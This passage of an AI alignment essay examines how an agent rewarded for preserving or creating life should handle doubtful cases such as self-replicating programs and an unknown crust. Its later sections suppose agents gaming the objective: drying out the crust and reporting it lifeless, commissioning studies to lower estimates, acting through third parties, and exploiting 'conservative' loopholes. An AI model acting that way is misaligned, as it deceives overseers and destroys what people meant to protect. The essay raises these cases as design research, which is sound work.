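Asking the public might not settle much either. Beisbart and Reuter, in *What Is the Folk Concept of Life?* (2021), asked people about imaginary entities that lacked one typical feature of life. When the entities weren't made of cells, 36% of participants denied that they were living beings and 52% didn't. Most participants accepted that an entity could be a living being even if it couldn't reproduce. In another of their studies, people thought first of growth, breathing and reproduction, but they were more likely to say that every living species consists of cells or organic matter.

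Beisbart and Reuter conclude that people treat life as a natural kind, a category that exists in nature whether or not anyone has named it, with an essence that science can discover. They excluded about half of the people they recruited, mostly for answers that conflicted with current science, so the result may describe scientifically minded people better than people in general. If they are right, many people asked whether a virus is alive would say that it depends on what biologists find, and the agent may already know what biologists have found.

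### Extrapolating the concept

Armstrong has proposed that an AI should learn to extend its concepts to new situations as people would want, which he calls concept extrapolation. The agent first looks for several rules that fit all its old examples but classify the new ones differently. It then chooses cautiously among them or asks people which one they meant.

In a benchmark from his group, a program trains on pictures of smiling faces with the word "happy" printed on them and unhappy faces with the word "sad". In later pictures, the word and the expression don't always match. A program that learns only one rule may classify the pictures by the word instead of the expression. A better program learns both rules, and a person can then choose between them with very little effort. Existing methods can find both rules, which is a real improvement on a system that doesn't detect the ambiguity.

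But the benchmark has only two rules to find, and it supplies the mixed pictures. Suppose every familiar living thing consists of cells, grows, reproduces and evolves, and familiar non-living things have none of these four features. The features can be combined in 16 ways, and the examples cover two, so people would have to decide about the other 14.

With 20 features, they would have to decide about 1,048,574. Most of those combinations don't occur in nature, but an optimiser could look for the ones that score well and then build them. Preferring simple rules reduces the number of questions, though "it reproduces" is a very simple rule and lets in computer programs. (A conservative concept would count nothing new until people said otherwise.)

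### Natural abstractions

More hopefully, some concepts may survive changes of theory because they reflect the structure of the world. Temperature survived the arrival of quantum mechanics, so de Blanc's agent could probably have found it again in its new model. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that a wide range of intelligent systems would independently arrive at many everyday concepts. If "living thing" is one of these concepts, an AI with a completely new ontology would still contain something that matches it.

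*Natural Latents* (2025) makes part of this precise. A latent is a quantity that an agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. It is natural if, once the agent knows it, one observation gives no further information about the others, and if the agent can still work it out when any single observation is missing. "Horse" comes close to meeting both conditions. Given that an animal is a horse, the shape of its teeth gives little more information about its hooves, and the agent can identify it as a horse from either the teeth or the hooves alone.

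The paper proves that these conditions are necessary and sufficient for one agent to be sure that it can express its concept in terms of another's. But the theorem assumes that the two agents already make the same predictions about what they will observe. That assumption fits two experts with different vocabularies better than an agent before and after a scientific revolution. The theorem also shows only that a translation exists. *Natural Latents* acknowledges that the agents would still have to work out which words go with which latents.

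Experiments give the hypothesis some support. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues compared which items language models and image models treat as similar, and found that agreement rose as the language models became more capable. Agreement was still only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Two models could also agree about clear cases of life, such as horses, and still differ on boundary cases such as viruses.

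There is also reason to doubt that categories are natural in themselves. *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction* (2021) argues that the quality of an abstraction depends on which questions someone wants to use it to answer. For example, describing a table as a frictionless plane helps someone predict how a ball will roll on it, but doesn't help them choose a varnish.

### Whether life is a natural category

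According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most researchers think life is a natural kind and differs from non-life in kind, not merely in degree. The familiar evidence supports this view. Growth, metabolism, cells and evolution nearly always occur together in the things people usually encounter, so anyone who observes some of them can predict the rest.

Others think the word "life" covers several categories, and that biologists should speak separately of metabolic life and evolutionary life. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), a paper on whether AI systems could be alive, includes among its candidate definitions the view that life is a cluster of properties or a matter of degree. Under that view a thing can be somewhat alive, but someone still has to decide how much each property counts.

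How natural the category of life looks to an AI depends partly on the data it learns from. Viruses outnumber cells about ten to one, so most things that evolve are not cells. An AI that learned from a census of individual particles might treat "evolves" and "consists of cells" as separate categories, while one that learned from photographs would find a single category with both properties.

An optimiser would also weaken the tendency of life's features to occur together. They do so because natural selection produced them together, in organisms that had to maintain and reproduce themselves. An agent separates these features when it fills tanks with cells that can't divide, or computers with programs that copy themselves but have no metabolism. As a result, "life" could become a poor category for describing the world, even if it was a natural one when the agent started.

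The natural abstraction hypothesis probably gives good reason to expect that an AI's concept of life will still include dogs and oaks, much as the human concept did after biologists abandoned vitalism. It gives little reason to expect agreement about viruses. Narrower categories may be a safer basis for the AI's objective. "Horse" and "descendant of an organism living today" depend less on any general theory of life, though genetic engineers can already blur the boundaries of both.

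## Acting under doubt about what is alive

An agent will often have to act before anyone has settled whether a thing counts as alive. It could follow any of several rules, and two decisions show how much those rules differ.

The agent can create a trillion self-replicating programs, which would take about three kilowatt-hours of electricity based on the earlier energy estimate. It also plans to plant ten trees on a rocky slope, but that would destroy the only 50 known patches of an unfamiliar dark crust. The crust grows slowly and fills in scratches, but the agent can't detect any cells or DNA in it. Suppose the agent assigns a one-in-ten-thousand chance that the programs count as alive and a 30% chance that the crust does.

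### Expected value

The usual rule is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choose the action with the highest total. If anything alive is worth one point, the programs are worth

10¹² × 1/10,000 = 10⁸,

or 100 million expected lives. Eighty trillion programs would be worth as much as everyone on Earth, and copying them would use about as much electricity as an American home uses in eight days. Becoming more sceptical hardly helps. If the agent lowered its credence to one in a billion, it could make up the difference by creating 100,000 times as many programs.

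The crust is worth 50 × 0.3, or 15 expected lives, so the agent would not destroy it to gain ten trees. But it would destroy all 50 patches to get enough electricity to copy 150,001 programs. That is about 1.5 joules, roughly enough to lift an apple one metre.

Sebo (2023), in *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, calls a similar problem "Pascal's bugging". Microbes may have only a tiny chance of being able to feel, but there are so many of them that a utilitarian who multiplies the numbers might have to put them before people. Sebo thinks utilitarians should accept this in theory but have practical reasons to put humans first for now, because nobody knows how to improve a microbe's life and because a large, happy future population may depend on humanity surviving. Neither reason would restrain an agent with a life objective, since it can already make more programs and might not need people to keep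 them running.

Another possible solution is to ignore very small probabilities. If the agent disregarded anything with less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being alive, it would give the programs no value. But an optimiser would then look for something just as easy to make that just met the threshold, and a trillion of those would count as a billion expected lives.

### Three kinds of caution

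Cautious people don't always maximise expected value. Clatterbuck's *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience* distinguishes three kinds of caution. In its example, a donor can help either 100 million farmed shrimp, which have a 10% chance of being sentient, or 1,000 people. Helping the shrimp raises the value of each life from −0.01 to 0, and helping the people raises it from 10 to 50.

| | Expected value | With extra weight on bad outcomes | With extra weight on making no difference |
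|---|---|---|---|
| Help the shrimp | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Help the people | −50,000 | −140,000 | 40,000 |

The middle column squares the probability of doing better than the worst outcome, which gives that outcome more weight. The worst outcome is that the shrimp are sentient and nobody helps them, so this kind of caution favours the shrimp even more strongly than expected value does. The last column measures the change from doing nothing and squares the probability that the donor makes any difference. This favours the people, because money spent on shrimp has a 90% chance of achieving nothing.

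An aversion to wasted effort is too weak to stop the agent from making the programs, though it sounds like the right attitude to them. Squaring their one-in-ten-thousand chance of being alive reduces their value from 100 million lives to 10,000, but the agent can recover the loss by making ten thousand times as many. It could also make 10,000 different kinds of doubtful thing. If each kind had an independent one-in-ten-thousand chance of being alive, there would be a 63% chance that at least one was. Clatterbuck warns that such chances may not be independent, and for programs they almost certainly aren't, since most of the doubt is about whether any software can be alive.

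The remaining kind of caution is ambiguity aversion, a preference for acting on well-founded probabilities over guesses. Someone who has watched a coin land heads in about half of 1,000 flips has good reason to bet on it. Someone who knows nothing about the coin might also say 50%, but could reasonably refuse the same bet. The agent's one-in-ten-thousand estimate is a guess, because nobody has a record of how often programs turn out to be alive.

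A common way to formalise this attitude is to replace each guess with a range and judge every action by the least favourable end of that range. If the programs' range runs from zero to one in a thousand, creating them adds no value. If the crust's range runs from 1% to 90%, destroying it counts as losing 45 lives, which is far more than ten trees are worth. Clatterbuck also suggests funding research to narrow such ranges, which clearly makes sense for the crust.

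### Planning for the worst definition

An agent could also drop probabilities and plan for whichever definition of life makes its action look worst. Let D be the set of definitions that its designers admit, and S_d(a) the score of action a under definition d. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

min_{d in D} S_d(a).

The result depends on whether S measures the total amount of life or the change the action causes. Suppose the neighbourhood already has 1,000 trees, and the designers allow for two definitions of life, a narrow one that counts only trees and a broad one that also counts the crust.

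| | Narrow definition | Broad definition | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total if the agent spares the crust | 1,000 | 1,050 | 1,000 |
| Total if it plants the trees | 1,010 | 1,010 | 1,010 |
| Change if it spares the crust | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Change if it plants the trees | +10 | −40 | −40 |

An agent destroys the crust if it compares totals but spares it if it compares changes. Counting fewer things can never raise a total, so the worst case for a total is always the narrowest definition, and the agent doesn't protect anything that definition leaves out. Clatterbuck's shrimp fare better because their lives start out with negative value, so the worst case is that they count. That can't happen under a life objective, which gives no living thing a negative value.

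Neither version creates the programs, as long as at least one admissible definition excludes software. But an agent that compares changes can behave unreasonably if its list includes an unreasonable definition. If someone adds a definition that counts flames as alive, the agent will hesitate to put out a fire, no matter how few people accept that definition.

### The conservative concept

Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* recommends teaching an AI a concept that is simple and covers as few things as possible. Suppose someone is thinking of a kind of number that includes 3, 5, 13 and 19 but not 4, 14 or 28. At least four concepts fit all seven examples.

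| Concept | How many numbers it admits |
|---|---|
| Odd numbers | Infinitely many |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 |

A learner that optimizes only for simplicity will choose the odd numbers, and so admit −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹, which are very unlike the examples. A list of the four examples admits the least, but it isn't simple and it excludes every new case. A conservative learner would choose the odd numbers from 3 to 19 or, with a little more complexity, the primes in that range.

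A commenter on the entry suggested that this amounts to training a classifier with a heavy penalty for false positives. That wouldn't be enough by itself to separate the four concepts, because they all classify the seven examples perfectly and would incur no penalty.

Arbital illustrates the idea with an AI that has to make a burrito that is safe to eat. Its programmers show it five burritos and five other things. None of the other things is a poisoned burrito, so the simplest rule that separates the two groups need not exclude poison. If the programmers add an example poisoned with botulinum toxin, the AI might still allow ricin, and if they add ricin, it might still allow radioactive iodine. A conservative concept is instead based on what the good examples have in common. All five burritos are free of poison, including poisons nobody thought of, so a rule that stays close enough to them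 should exclude poisoned burritos. The rule must still allow a sixth burrito that isn't an exact copy. It must also describe burritos rather than pictures of burritos, since a poisoned one can look perfect.

In a related discussion on Arbital, one participant doubted that this needs separate research, because any agent able to learn "definitely a burrito" could aim for that. Another asked whether this argument assumed a rating machine that the agent couldn't tamper with and that recognised every poison, including ones unknown to its builders. This is a good question, because anyone who could build such a machine would already have solved most of the problem.

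Conservative planning applies the same idea to methods as well as results. To make a burrito, an AI that plans conservatively buys ingredients and cooks them, even if it could assemble one with molecular machines. If an unusual step has real advantages, the AI can flag it and let a person decide.

A concept of life learned conservatively from horses, oaks, mushrooms and bacteria would exclude the programs, so the agent would gain nothing by creating them. It would probably exclude the crust as well, in which case the agent would give it no weight and plant its trees. Conservative planning might not prevent this, because clearing ground before planting is an ordinary step.

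The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2016), which announced a research agenda, helps explain what went wrong. It describes a cooking robot that finds the fridge understocked and has to work out whether cats are food. A conservative robot assumes they aren't, since it is safer to count too few things as food than too many. This protects the cat because the robot may use only what counts as food. The agent, however, has to protect what counts as life, so excluding doubtful cases puts the crust in danger. To be conservative about destruction, the agent would need a narrow concept of what it may destroy.

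### Asking people

People would probably say that the programs don't count, and would want to study the crust before deciding. Asking them therefore works well for both decisions, provided that the agent recognises when to ask and leaves the crust alone until it has an answer.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor et al., 2016) discusses a method called KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning. The system keeps every hypothesis that fits its examples so far. It classifies a new case only if all the remaining hypotheses agree, and otherwise asks a person. Each answer eliminates at least one hypothesis, so a system that starts with ten definitions of life needs at most nine answers.

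This method works only if one of the system's hypotheses is right. Suppose the system starts with three: living things consist of cells, living things reproduce with variation, and living things are currently producing their own parts. People say a fresh steak isn't alive, which eliminates the first. They say a mule is alive, which eliminates the second, and that a dry seed is alive, which eliminates the third. After three sensible answers, the system has no hypotheses left. Taylor and her co-authors also note that efficient versions of the method exist only for simple sets of hypotheses.

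Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, combine asking a mentor with planning for the worst case. Their idealised agent considers a set of models of the world, maximises its expected reward under the least favourable one, and can hand any decision to the mentor. They prove that, given an assumption about its models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent very probably won't cause an unprecedented event, even if nobody has specified which events to avoid. In the long run it performs at least about as well as its mentor, and the probability that it hands over a decision falls to zero. It is encouraging that the agent eventually rarely needs to ask. But its models describe how the world behaves, and an agent can predict exactly what a digger will do to the crust without knowing whether the crust counts as alive.

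Experiments on language models suggest that doubtful cases are hard to recognise. In 2025 Polina Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta tested 20 models on questions that had no good answer, for example because they left out a necessary detail or rested on a false premise. Larger models did little better than smaller ones, and training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse, on average, at declining to answer.

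The way people score a model also matters. In the same year, OpenAI published results for two of its models on a test of short factual questions. The first declined to answer 1% of them and got 75% wrong, while the second declined 52% and got 26% wrong. The first model had slightly more correct answers, 24% against 22%, so a ranking by correct answers alone would have put it first. A life objective that gives points only for finished work would similarly discourage an AI from asking questions.

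An agent that asks about doubtful cases also needs someone to answer. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), proposes citizens' panels of 150 to 450 people to decide which precautions are proportionate for beings that might be sentient. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (2025), reply that so many people could hardly discuss anything properly, that experts would end up choosing the options, and that every new case would need its own panel. An agent that invented new organisms would soon overwhelm the panels. The panels would cope better if the agent gained nothing from doubtful creations, because it would then have less reason to ask about them.

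### A high bar for credit and a low bar for protection

When an agent decides what to make, the main danger is counting too much as life. When it decides what to destroy, the main danger is counting too little. A designer can allow for both by setting separate thresholds. Let Gᵢ be the number of things of kind i that the agent adds to the world, and Lᵢ the number it destroys. The score is

Σ aᵢGᵢ − Σ bᵢLᵢ.

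The credit weight aᵢ is zero unless people are nearly certain that kind i counts, while the protection weight bᵢ is positive whenever there is a realistic chance that it does. The two weights are equal for undisputed living things such as trees. If each patch of crust has a protection weight of 1, planting the trees scores 10 − 50 = −40, so the agent looks for another slope.

| Rule | Create a trillion programs? | Destroy the crust for ten trees? |
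|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Yes | No, but it would for 150,001 programs |
| Worst case, comparing totals | No | Yes |
| Worst case, comparing changes | No | No |
| Conservative concept | No | Yes |
| Asking people | Probably not | Not before it has an answer |
| Separate thresholds | No | No |

Separate thresholds work much like planning for the worst change, except that the agent judges each kind of thing on its own. The difference would matter if every admissible definition counted either both the crust and the programs or neither. An agent planning for the worst change could then compensate for clearing the slope by making 41 programs. With separate thresholds, the programs count for nothing, so they can't offset any loss.

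The two decisions deserve different treatment because one is usually easier to reverse. If people conclude next year that such programs are alive, the agent can make them then, but it can't bring back a crust it has destroyed if that turns out to have been alive. When creation is irreversible, as with mirror bacteria, the agent has a further reason to set a high bar for it.

The low bar for protection is similar to thresholds proposed in recent work on moral status. Birch calls a being a sentience candidate if the evidence makes its sentience a realistic possibility and is good enough to design precautions around. He argues that people tend to do terrible harm when they treat sentient beings as though they felt nothing, while the opposite mistake is often less serious and easier to control. In *The Edge of the Moral Circle*, Sebo (2024) compares Birch's book with his own and says a being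 deserves at least some consideration if it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of mattering. Both write about beings that might matter morally, which isn't the same as being alive. The high bar for credit is essentially Arbital's conservative concept, which is about what an AI should make.

The crust would be well above Sebo's threshold, while the programs, at one in ten thousand, would fall below it. The agent would therefore get no credit for creating the programs, and people could delete them freely.

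Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that caution alone doesn't determine which mistake to avoid. Someone worried about fish will want to ban painful kinds of fishing until there is good evidence that fish feel nothing, while someone worried about the people who catch and eat fish will want to allow them until there is good evidence of pain. They are right, but the rule about life is more specific than "be cautious" because it names the mistake to avoid in each case. It still puts the burden of protecting the crust on whoever wanted the trees. If people needed the slope for food, most of them would want a different answer.

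### Washing hands

A pair of hands can carry over a million bacteria. Bacteria are alive by every serious definition, so an agent that subtracted one point for each one it killed would treat handwashing as a mass killing. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong make the same point about antibiotics, which would seem monstrous if each microbe mattered as much as a person. Changing the thresholds wouldn't help, because bacteria exceed both.

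Changing what the agent counts helps more. If it counted the kinds of microbe lost instead of the individual cells killed, it could wash hands freely. It might still refuse to dig a ditch, because a gram of soil can contain thousands of kinds of microbe and the agent couldn't be sure that all of them also live elsewhere.

A list of exempt activities, in the spirit of conservative planning, would deal with both. People have always washed, cooked and dug, so the agent could treat these as permitted at roughly their present scale. People would have to write the list, because an agent that exempted every common activity would also exempt clearing rainforest.

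### When protection gets in the way

Suppose the slope is the only suitable site for a clinic that would save 40 lives. If the agent gave each person and each patch of crust a weight of 1, it would refuse to build the clinic. The low bar should therefore decide only whether the crust gets some protection. How much it gets could depend on the most similar familiar thing, such as a patch of lichen, which few people would put before a patient. Similarly, a being that meets Sebo's one-in-a-thousand bar gets some consideration, but not necessarily an equal share.

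The rule also favours whatever is already there. An engineered coral that could survive in warmer seas might earn no credit while people doubted whether it counted, yet a slime of doubtful status on the dying reef would be a reason not to disturb the site. People can reduce this drawback by approving the coral themselves, after which it counts in full, and the agent can move some of the slime before starting work.

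Protecting things that might be alive also gives people a way to obstruct each other. Someone who wanted to stop the tree planting could spread such a thing across the slope the night before. Designers could limit the low bar for protection to things already there when the project was proposed, but they would need an exception for digital minds, whose claim to protection doesn't depend on when they were made.

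### Acting through other people

An agent that gets no credit for making programs itself might persuade a company to make them. Separate thresholds remove this incentive, because things that are only doubtfully alive earn no credit whoever creates them. But bacteria meet the high threshold for credit, so the agent still has an incentive to fill tanks with them or persuade someone else to.

Separate thresholds help only when it is unclear whether something is alive, and bacteria are clearly alive. The agent also needs a limit, such as a target population for each kind of organism, beyond which extra organisms don't count towards its objective. MIRI lists a broader version of this idea among its research problems under the name mild optimisation, which means that a system should stop once it has achieved its goal reasonably well.

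The agent could also get others to destroy things, for example by leasing the slope to a quarry company and planting its trees on land it received in exchange. The objective would therefore have to penalize the agent for losses it knowingly brings about through others. It shouldn't penalize every loss the agent fails to prevent, or the agent would start interfering with how other people clean their sinks. An agent with a low bar for protection can hardly do without a distinction between doing harm and allowing it. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong note that Birch's principles, which concern causing suffering, leave room for such a distinction.

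### Loopholes in "conservative"

Arbital warns that a powerful optimiser will search for loopholes in the conservative concept too. Suppose the concept admits only dogs within the range of existing breeds. A Great Dane weighs about 60 kilograms and a Chihuahua less than 3, so an agent that maximises the number of dogs on a fixed supply of meat will breed Chihuahuas, then select the least active ones because they eat less. Each would be a normal dog, but keeping a billion of them in a warehouse would not be normal, even though the agent could get there through ordinary steps such as buying food and adding kennels. To rule this out, the planner would have to treat scale itself as unusual.

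Arbital considers a safeguard that treats a thing as exceptional if it alone both passes the conservative test and has some special property that the optimiser is searching for. This might catch the laziest Chihuahua in the world, for example. But Arbital points out that any event the AI plans is special in at least one way, because the AI planned it, so a careless version of the safeguard would flag everything. Arbital also suggests sending unusual steps to people for checking, but people who see hundreds of warnings a day stop reading them.

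The low bar also has loopholes. An agent that wanted the slope could dry out the crust, wait until it stopped growing, and report that the rocks had a lifeless stain. It could also commission studies until one lowered the estimate below the bar. The protection should therefore depend on the crust's condition before the agent interfered, and on an estimate that the agent doesn't control.

### If there is no true boundary

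Machery's doubts about defining life raise a deeper objection, that there may be no fact about whether the crust is alive. In that case, 30% isn't the probability of anything, and a cautious agent has no true boundary to stay clear of.

A designer could instead use the number to mean the share of published definitions of life that count a thing as alive. If one of the 135 definitions in the list mentioned earlier counts self-replicating programs as alive, their share is 0.7%, well above Sebo's bar, and removing a worm from an infected computer would count as a loss. Alternatively, the number could mean the share of well-informed people who would object to destroying the thing. Hardly anyone would object to deleting a worm, but quite a few might object to scraping off the only known patches of a self-repairing crust. This second meaning fits the purpose better, since the designers want to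 protect what people would regret losing, though it makes the crust's safety depend on public opinion.

The agent may also be able to act without a complete boundary. It could sort things into those that clearly count as alive, those that clearly don't, and unsettled cases, then look for plans that don't depend on the unsettled ones. If it plants its trees on bare ground nearby, nobody needs to know what the crust is. This won't always be possible, and the line between clear and unsettled cases is itself vague. The agent also has an incentive to misplace that line, because if it decides that the crust clearly doesn't count, it gains room for ten trees. Unfamiliar things should therefore start out as unsettled, and only people should be able to reclassify them.
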